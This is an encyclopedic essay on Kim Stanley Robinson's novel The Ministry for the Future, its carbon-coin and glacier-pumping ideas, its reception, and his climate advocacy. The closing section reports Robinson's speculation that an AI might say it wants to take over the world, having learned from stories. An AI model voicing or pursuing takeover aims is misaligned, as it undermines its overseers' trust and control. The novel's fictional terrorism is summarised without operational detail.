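The Ministry exists before the heat wave. Robinson takes its legal basis from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, which allows its members to set up new subsidiary bodies. In the chapter that Science Friday reprinted as *'The Ministry for the Future' Imagines A Dark But Hopeful Future*, the treaty's members use this provision to found an agency that will speak for future generations and for living things that can't speak for themselves. It opens in Zurich in January 2025 under Mary Murphy, a former foreign minister of Ireland, and has almost no power. Frank, who is badly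 traumatised, kidnaps Mary one night and demands that she do more.

Mary and Frank appear in only some of the 106 short chapters. Others take the form of meeting minutes, riddles and the life story of a carbon atom, and many are accounts by unnamed witnesses. Robinson calls these accounts his great discovery for the book. He had read collections of real eyewitness accounts and noticed that witnesses usually speak years later, summarise what happened and say what it came to mean. This way of telling suited a story spread over decades and continents.

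### Sulphur and ice

India acts first, without waiting for international approval. Its air force sprays sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms a haze that reflects sunlight, as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did. Temperatures drop for a while, but the carbon dioxide remains in the air, and the sea keeps absorbing it and growing more acidic.

Robinson has since corrected some of this. The Paris Agreement does not forbid geoengineering, although one chapter implies that it does, and he has learned that limestone or diamond dust might do less harm to the ozone layer than sulphur. He is less patient with the standard objection that temperatures would leap if the spraying ever stopped. He answers that this would happen only if people sprayed for years while still burning fossil fuels, and that critics treat the worst plan as the normal one. He is right about the physics, but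 a government that starts spraying can't guarantee that the rest of the world will cut its emissions in the meantime.

He is much keener on his plan for Antarctica. Water under a glacier lubricates it, so the ice slides faster into the sea. In the novel, crews drill through the fastest glaciers and pump the water to the surface, where it freezes. The ice then settles onto rock and slows down. A glaciologist gave Robinson the idea, and he thought it was new until he came across a 2018 proposal in *Nature*. He sees no obvious harmful side effects. Pumping would not reduce heat, though, so it could save coastal cities without helping anyone in Uttar Pradesh. An entrepreneur has taken an interest in the idea after reading about it in the novel, according to Davour (2026), in *Kan science fiction rädda klimatet?*.

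### The carbon coin

The Ministry's main contribution is a new currency. In lines from the novel that Blue Mass Group posted as *from Ministry for the Future by Kim Stanley Robinson* (2021), the big central banks jointly issue one coin for every ton of carbon dioxide that someone removes from the air or refrains from emitting. They promise that a coin will never fall below a certain price and that its value will rise over the coming decades. They can promise this because they create the dollars, euros and yuan they would use to buy the coins back.

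Suppose the guaranteed price starts at $50 and rises by 3 per cent a year. A farmer whose fields absorb 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide receives 100 coins. The farmer can sell them at once for at least $5,000, or keep them for twenty years and get about $9,000.

Oil companies and oil-producing states also earn coins for leaving their reserves in the ground, according to Kanebridge News' *Could a 'Carbon Coin' Save the Planet?* A barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide when burned, so a state that leaves a million barrels untouched earns 430,000 coins, worth $21.5 million. If it could have pumped the oil for $30 a barrel and sold it for $70, it has given up $40 million in profit. The guaranteed price would have to be about $93 a tonne to match that. At that price, ending the roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that people emit each year would cost about $3.7 trillion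 a year.

Inspectors also have to check all of this. They can measure how much carbon is in the farmer's soil, though they must keep returning to make sure it stays there. Oil left in the ground is harder to verify, because they have to establish that the state would really have pumped it and that another country isn't pumping more to fill the gap. They also need to make sure nobody else collects coins for the same tonnes. In the novel, this takes a bureaucracy too big for any single bank to afford, so the central banks pay for it together.

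The idea comes from Delton Chen, an Australian civil engineer. Robinson found by chance a 2018 paper Chen had co-written, "Hypothesis for a Risk Cost of Carbon", and contacted him, according to the business site Trellis. Chen reviewed the novel with him before publication, and Robinson gave him a cameo. Chen is still developing the scheme. In *The Carbon Reward*, published in 2026, he is confident that it can close the gap in climate finance, but he wants a professional feasibility study first.

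Economists have mostly been sceptical. On the Yale podcast Pricing Nature, in *Could a New Global Currency Help Avoid the Climate Crisis?*, Suzi Kerr of the Environmental Defense Fund pointed out that cutting emissions takes workers, minerals and equipment, and that new money doesn't create any of them. In a recession it can put idle people to work, but at other times the carbon projects have to bid workers and materials away from other uses, and prices rise. Bill English, formerly of the Federal Reserve, expected a large increase in inflation, because the scheme would need several trillion dollars a year, while American currency in circulation came to about $2 trillion. Sam Kortum, a Yale economist, objected to paying people for what they refrain from doing, since someone could announce a plan to fly business class and then ask for a reward for flying economy.

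Kerr's objection is the most serious, because even perfect inspectors wouldn't solve it. The novel partly answers it with digital money that stops the rich from hiding wealth from taxes (Green, 2021, *Can the World's Bankers Really Save the Climate?*). Heavy taxation would restrain other spending and free some of the workers and materials that the carbon projects need. But governments that could collect such taxes could also pay for the projects directly. Naidu wondered what the coin adds to cash payments, and concluded that its advantage is mainly political, since only central banks can steer the whole world economy. Robinson replied that he didn't know whether cash would work as well.

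Robinson conceded that he should not have based the carbon coin in *The Ministry for the Future* on blockchain, the technology behind bitcoin. Maria Farrell had criticised blockchain's electricity use in *The Ministry of the Future* (2021), a seminar that Henry Farrell edited about the novel.

### The Children of Kali

The Children of Kali, a network that forms in India after the heat wave, kill executives they hold responsible for emissions, blow up coal plants and infect cattle with mad cow disease so that people will stop eating beef. They also bring down dozens of passenger jets with swarms of tiny drones. People become afraid to fly, and airships eventually replace many of the planes. The saboteurs in *Antarctica* had tried to spare lives, but by 2020 Robinson was imagining a campaign that kills thousands of ordinary passengers and partly succeeds.

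The Ministry may be involved in the violence. Mary's deputy, Badim, runs a secret "black wing", and Robinson never reveals exactly what it has done. He describes Mary's lawful work as the surface of the novel and Badim's as a second story underneath, with too few clues for readers to solve it. They have to imagine what Badim authorised and decide what they would have allowed. Robinson says he did not feel comfortable judging the violence himself.

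That is a defensible way to write a novel, but Robinson doesn't treat all the deaths alike. He describes the heat wave hour by hour but reports the plane crashes from a distance. Belle Waring, another contributor to the seminar, imagined the missing scene, in which she comforts her daughters as their plane goes down. Robinson agreed that it belonged in the book. Including it would make it much harder for readers to count the attacks on planes as progress.

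### Reception

Most admirers of the novel first praise its opening chapter. Bill Gates wrote in 2022 that it did "a better job than any other book I've read" of showing how heat kills. Wolfe thought the opening might be the most harrowing passage in Robinson's fiction. Others liked the book's treatment of policy. A reviewer at the LSE read it as a huge scenario exercise about how finance could become part of the solution, and the Lowy Institute's *Book review* suggested that Robinson might be right to put boring bureaucrats in charge. Barack Obama named the novel one of his favourite books of 2020.

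Even sympathetic readers had doubts about *The Ministry for the Future* as a novel. Vaze's review, titled *The Ministry of the Future*, found only "a thin veneer of a storyline" over the economics and geoengineering. A Current Affairs review (2021) said Robinson had done a great service by bringing so many proposals to a wide audience, but that the book was longer than it needed to be.

Robinson told Prengaman that some critics in India called the opening "disaster porn" and said he should have set it in his own country. He answered that a similar heat wave could strike the United States, but that he also wanted a weak electricity grid, and northern India had the humidity and dense population. He meant the chapter to be a brutal shock, and he refuses to read it aloud because he finds it too harsh. His answer explains why he chose India, but not why readers watch millions of Indians die through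 the eyes of an American. The magazine Outlook India, however, recommended the novel to its readers.

In the seminar, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò noticed that disaster changes India far more than it changes the rich countries. Indians vote out their government and rebuild their farming after the heat wave, while central bankers agree to issue a coin after a flood destroys Los Angeles. Táíwò asked whether persuading elites to accept a new financial instrument was the best that people in rich countries could do. Robinson felt he couldn't win, because critics said he trusted the elite if he wrote about banks and left the hard work to distant people of colour if he wrote about India.

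Green, a political scientist, complained that the bankers let Robinson skip domestic politics, and that the novel contains no mass mobilisation. Robinson refuted the second charge by listing thirteen chapters that contain strikes, riots, occupations and the like. He also denied that bankers save the climate in the book, since they act only under pressure from people and events. That leaves open Naidu's question of what would stop them from later abandoning the coin. Naidu observed that in the novel only the bureaucrats' consciences, terrorist attacks and midnight visits from traumatised radicals prevent this.

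Henry Farrell doubted that international officials would have so much room to act. He expected powerful states to increase their control over the world economy, and climate policy to advance mostly where it suited them. Events since then have favoured his view. The United States has withdrawn from climate diplomacy since Donald Trump's re-election in 2024, and Prengaman describes it as hostile even to other countries' efforts.

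Robinson's earlier books had won Hugo, Nebula and Locus awards. *The Ministry for the Future* was not a finalist for the Hugo or the Nebula, and it came fourth in the Locus poll for best science fiction novel. The British Science Fiction Association shortlisted it, and the French translation won the Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire for best foreign novel in 2024. Robinson doesn't plan a sequel, but his next novel will also be about climate change, in the Arctic.

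## Public commentator on climate and the future

Robinson already had some public standing when *The Ministry for the Future* came out in October 2020. Time magazine put him on its list of environmental heroes in 2008, and he received the Robert A. Heinlein Award in 2016 and the Arthur C. Clarke Foundation's award for imagination in 2018. An asteroid was also named Kimrobinson in 2016. After 2020, people increasingly wanted him to say what governments should do. According to Prengaman, by the late summer of 2026 he had spoken at more than 600 events since the novel appeared, or about two a week.

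In an interview with the newsletter writer Sam Matey (2026), Robinson called it peculiar for a novelist to be "suddenly cast as a public intellectual", because the two jobs are so different. He thinks one novelist's skill carries over, that of listening and imagining what it is like to be someone else. But audiences keep asking him the same questions, and he worries about repeating an answer that was right in 2021 but is wrong now. He rarely writes opinion pieces and has never joined social media.

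Middlebury College in Vermont gave Robinson an honorary doctorate on 24 May 2026. He told the 558 graduates that a commencement address is a literary genre about the future, so he would give them a utopian science fiction story. He also told them that every generation has faced something unprecedented, but that the present is "more unprecedented than ever before" (Middlebury College, 2026).

### Summits and petrostates

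The members of the Paris Agreement meet every year at a UN climate conference, or COP. Robinson spoke at COP26 in Glasgow in November 2021 and told McKinnon that it took him months to make sense of what he had seen. Middlebury's announcement of his speech also lists invitations to the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024 and to COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in 2025.

Robinson defended the COPs to McKinnon in early 2023. They decide by consensus, which makes them slow and weak, but it also means that every country has accepted whatever they decide. He compares the agreement to a marriage because it is a promise that nobody can enforce. He thinks critics overlook the gradual gains, such as the fund that COP27 created in 2022 to help poor countries recover from climate disasters. The fund was still empty when he praised it. Progress on fossil fuels has also been slow. Prengaman notes that no COP named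 them as the cause of warming until 2023.

Robinson attended the middle week of COP30, because the first days are ceremonial and the last ones happen behind closed doors. He came home delighted. The delegates were mostly much younger than he was, many were Indigenous people from the Amazon, and all were excited about saving the world. He told Matey that the COP is a utopian space that appears somewhere for two weeks every year and then vanishes. He also called it a cracked mirror. In his view, people who complain about it are really complaining about the divided countries it reflects, and the work that counts happens in legislatures, central banks and energy companies. This is a reasonable view of what a conference can do, but it understates the COPs' own responsibility. They work by consensus, which gives every oil exporter something close to a veto.

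In early 2023, Robinson set out a plan in the magazine Noema for persuading petrostates, which he defines as countries that get at least half their national income from fossil fuels, to leave those fuels in the ground. He argues that they would go bankrupt if they kept their Paris promises, because oil pays for their schools and police. He puts full compensation for the unsold fuel at about $500 trillion. Under his plan, petrostates would have to settle for much less, paid over the century it would have taken them to sell the fuel. Central banks would create the money. In return, the petrostates would give up some sovereignty, as members of the European Union do, and let inspectors check that the money went to green projects.

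Readers objected that paying petrostates to leave their fuel in the ground was like paying serial killers not to kill. Robinson admits that the scheme feels like extortion, but notes that the rich countries bought the fuel and burned it. He calls his approach "eco-realpolitik", by which he means making accommodations without demonising anyone. His list of petrostates wrongly includes Mexico, Brazil and South Africa, which fall far short of his own threshold. The cost is a bigger problem. Even at a tenth of full compensation, the payments would average $500 billion a year, and he proposed this while governments were still seeking the first contribution to the disaster fund.

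### Clean energy, adequacy and the "death cult"

By early 2026, Robinson thought clean energy had become cheaper than fossil fuels. "The game has been won. It's just not over yet," he told Matey. He added that nobody has to pay extra to go green any more. That is true of new electricity in most of the world, but clean steel, cement and jet fuel still cost more than the ordinary kind. Robinson doesn't expect cheap solar power to be enough by itself, and he thinks getting the carbon back out of the air will take decades or even centuries.

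Matey belongs to the "abundance" movement, associated with the journalist Ezra Klein, which wants governments to remove obstacles to building homes and clean power. Robinson doesn't mind the programme but dislikes the name, which to him suggests a business group promising to make everyone even richer in a country where some people go hungry. He would aim for adequacy, in which everyone gets enough for a decent life, nobody gets more than ten times that, and progressive taxes take the rest.

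Matey replied that California has so many homeless people largely because its zoning rules prevent the building of apartments, the kind of problem abundance is meant to fix. Robinson was happy to support zoning reform as long as nobody called it deregulation, and he ended by promising to be more generous to the idea. They argued mostly about words. Their real difference was the limit on wealth, which is far more radical than anything in the abundance programme, and Robinson did not explain how a legislature would pass it.

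He was much harsher about the Trump administration, which has cut subsidies for green energy and put money into reopening coal plants. In September 2026, Prengaman quoted him calling its climate policy a "death cult response" and accusing officials of glorying in their own badness. He had already used the phrase with Matey about cuts to medical research. The administration says its policies are practical, reduce red tape and promote energy independence.

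Robinson's phrase "death cult" is a claim about Washington's motives, and he offers little evidence for it. He explains the petrostates' behaviour by their budgets and asks the world to accommodate them. The money in oil and coal would also explain much of what Washington does.

Robinson expects American policy to swing back towards climate action. He thinks this year's strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts weather worldwide, could help cause that shift. In the 250th year of American independence, he has also been reminding audiences that the revolutionaries lost repeatedly before they won.

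### Slowing the glaciers

Robinson now campaigns for a plan that appears in *The Ministry for the Future*, to pump water out from under Antarctic glaciers. Antarctica loses ice mainly when the ice slides into the sea. Most of it reaches the coast in ice streams, which are fast-moving bands within the ice sheet. Much of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on ground below sea level, and Robinson fears it could break up and raise the oceans by about four metres.

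Pressurized water under an ice stream supports part of the ice's weight. This reduces friction with the ground, so the stream slides faster. Slawek Tulaczyk, a glaciologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, compares the water to engine oil in KYUK's *'How do you buy time?'* (2026).

The Kamb Ice Stream in West Antarctica slowed almost to a halt by itself about 200 years ago, probably because the water beneath it drained away under a neighbouring ice stream. Robinson wants people to slow other ice streams deliberately by pumping out the water beneath them, as crews do in his novel. He points out that scientists already drill to the bottom of the ice sheet, so nobody would have to invent anything.

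Robinson concedes that pumping may not be physically possible. But he told Matey that there is "no particular downside" to trying, because it would not disturb the monsoon, whereas a haze of reflective particles in the stratosphere might. He complains that other environmentalists lump all forms of geoengineering together and reject them by reflex. He wants people to study each one on its merits.

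*Safeguarding the polar regions from dangerous geoengineering* (Siegert, Sevestre and colleagues, 2025), written by more than forty polar scientists, evaluates five geoengineering proposals, including pumping, and rejects them all.

Some of their objections concern harm. If engineers slowed one stream, ice would pile up behind it and change the slope of the surface. That could push water under neighbouring streams and speed them up. The Kamb itself may start moving again this century. At the coast, ice arriving from inland replaces what melts or breaks off. If that supply slows while the ocean keeps eroding the front, the glacier could retreat rapidly. Drilling could also contaminate ecosystems that have been sealed under the ice for thousands of years.

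Other objections are practical. Heat from the Earth and from friction keeps melting the underside of the ice, so the pumps could never stop. Robinson is right that people know how to drill through the ice, but keeping the holes open would be harder. An unheated borehole freezes shut within hours, and the moving ice would drag it away from its water channel within days or weeks. In 2012, a project at Lake Ellsworth in Antarctica spent about $13 million trying to open a three-kilometre hole for 24 hours, and failed. Pumping would require tens or hundreds of holes, operating through the winter for years. It would also take megawatts of power, in a region where delivering one barrel of fuel uses about twelve barrels of kerosene.

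These two sets of objections partly conflict, because pumps that can't move enough water can't destabilise an ice sheet either. The risk comes from a project that only partly works, since slowing the wrong stream might make the sea rise sooner. That possibility is enough to refute the claim that there is no downside.

Siegert and colleagues go too far, however, when they conclude that more research would waste time and money, since they also say that nobody knows how far the water level would have to fall. MacAyeal, Mankoff and Minchew (2024), in *Glacial Climate Intervention*, had called for research into whether engineering could preserve ice sheets at all, a much more modest request than Robinson's.

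The two sides also disagree about timing. Siegert and colleagues argue that clean technology is spreading fast enough for rapid cuts in emissions, and that glacier schemes would draw money and attention away from those cuts. Robinson shares their optimism about clean technology but thinks some of the ice may be lost before those cuts happen. He told Matey that what was a moral hazard in the 1990s "is now a practical necessity". Siegert and colleagues' estimate of about 3°C of warming by 2100 under current policies gives his view some support.

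### What the novel has led to

Robinson advises the Institute for Glacier Stewardship, a small non-profit that hopes to try the idea. He calls it the Ice Preservation Institute in Matey's interview, but KYUK and Davour both give the correct name. Its founder, Alex Luebke, read about the pumping in *The Ministry for the Future* and asked the first glaciologist he could find whether it would work. This was Tulaczyk, who had given Robinson the idea. Tulaczyk said yes, and he is now the project's head glaciologist.

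Davour heard this story from Robinson, who told it on stage in Sweden in November 2026, and it may have been embellished in the retelling. If it is broadly right, the novel connected an engineer with a scientist, Tulaczyk, but did not contribute to the science, which was already his.

The institute works on the Valerie Glacier in Alaska, which moved 150 feet in 18 days in July 2026. That is about two and a half metres a day, nearly as fast as the fast Antarctic ice streams. Twelve people took turns living on the ice that summer, measuring the glacier and the water beneath it. They have not pumped any of that water, and they don't yet know how thick the glacier is. The project's community liaison says the people of nearby Yakutat will decide whether the project goes further.

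Luebke is more cautious than Robinson about the risks. He told KYUK that trying to slow the glacier might speed it up, and added, "One hundred percent, there is a risk of that." Martin Truffer, a glaciologist at the University of Alaska Fairbanks and one of Siegert's co-authors, considers the research worthwhile but sees no realistic chance that the engineering will ever work. He doubts that anyone could lay pipe across such a badly crevassed, constantly moving surface.

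Even if the method worked on the Valerie Glacier in Alaska, it might fail in Antarctica. In Alaska, summer meltwater runs down from the surface to the bed, while in Antarctica nearly all of the water forms at the bed or comes up from the ground.

Other groups have come up with the same idea without obvious help from Robinson. Researchers on a Stanford project also want to run a field test in Alaska, and the Stanford Woods Institute's *Reducing the rate of sea level rise by slowing glacial motion* cites the Kamb Ice Stream as its inspiration.

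Two academic networks have also taken their names from the novel, the Oxford Ministry for the Future, which started in 2024, and the Uppsala Ministry for the Future, which followed in 2026. Both are interdisciplinary discussion groups, with even less power than the fictional Ministry has at the start of the novel. The Oxford group holds about three events a year to develop ideas for improving the world that have come up since the book was published. The two networks invited Robinson to Sweden for the talks in November 2026.

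The UN's Pact for the Future, which governments adopted in September 2024, commits them to protecting the interests of future generations, which is also the ministry's job in Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future*. Robinson welcomes the Pact as an idea whose time has come. He doesn't claim credit for it, and there is no good reason to give him any. UN members asked for the proposals that led to it in September 2020, a few weeks before the novel came out, and Wales had appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2016. Robinson's invitation to the summit that adopted the Pact shows that people at the UN knew his work, but not that he influenced the text.

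Boston University's *An Influential Imagination* claims more broadly that "global power brokers" have been paying attention to him, which calls for the same caution. They have invited him, praised him and recommended his book, but no central bank has issued a carbon coin.

### The Antarctic book and the Arctic novel

Robinson returned to Antarctica in *The Best Journey in the World: An Antarctic Story*, published on 1 December 2026. The book covers the history of the explorers, his own visits in 1995 and 2016, and the plan to slow the glaciers. In *Davis author Kim Stanley Robinson's new adventure memoir*, Turner (2026) reports that it opens with the words "Suddenly Antarctica is important" and finds it both clear-eyed and hopeful. Robinson had already told the pumping story in a novel, but readers of a memoir can reasonably ask how much of it is true.

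Robinson has started research for his Arctic novel and has visited Svalbard. Arctic sea ice already floats, so it adds almost nothing to sea level when it melts. But it reflects sunlight, and the dark water that replaces it absorbs heat and melts more ice. Robinson considers this problem much harder to deal with than Antarctica's because there is no single stream to pump. He has been talking to researchers at Cambridge and to ARIA, a British government agency that funds climate intervention research. Thickening or brightening sea ice was another of the five proposals that Siegert and colleagues rejected, so he will probably face the same argument again.

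### Artificial intelligence

Interviewers also ask Robinson about the Singularity, the predicted point at which machines improve themselves so fast that humans lose control of history. He rejected the idea in an interview from around 2015, when *Aurora* was his latest novel. In the excerpt published by e-flux Conversations as *Kim Stanley Robinson on AI and the future of history*, he said humans would "remain the responsible parties when it comes to history". He thought computers might soon pass for people in conversation, because people are easy to fool, but that they would still be tools, not conscious in the way humans are and not well placed to act in the world. In *Nature* in December 2024, he objected to the name "artificial intelligence".

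His doubts about what AI could do now look wrong. By late 2026, AI systems were completing long programming jobs by themselves and had solved famous open problems in mathematics. This does not settle whether they are conscious, so his view of their minds may still be right. His remark about responsibility may also hold as a moral claim, since people can be responsible for machines they no longer fully control. But as a forecast, "There will be no Singularity" looks much less likely to be right than it did in 2015.

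Robinson was less dismissive by early 2023, though he told McKinnon that the AI programs of the day wrote "absurdly simplistic texts". He suggested that an AI asked about its plans would say it wanted to take over the world, because it had learned from so many stories in which machines do. This could be dangerous even if he is right that AI is only a tool, because a program doesn't need to be conscious to imitate the machines in those stories. Robinson, who had already written a novel narrated by a computer, also told McKinnon that he found it much easier to imagine an AI producing a novel than people reaching another star.
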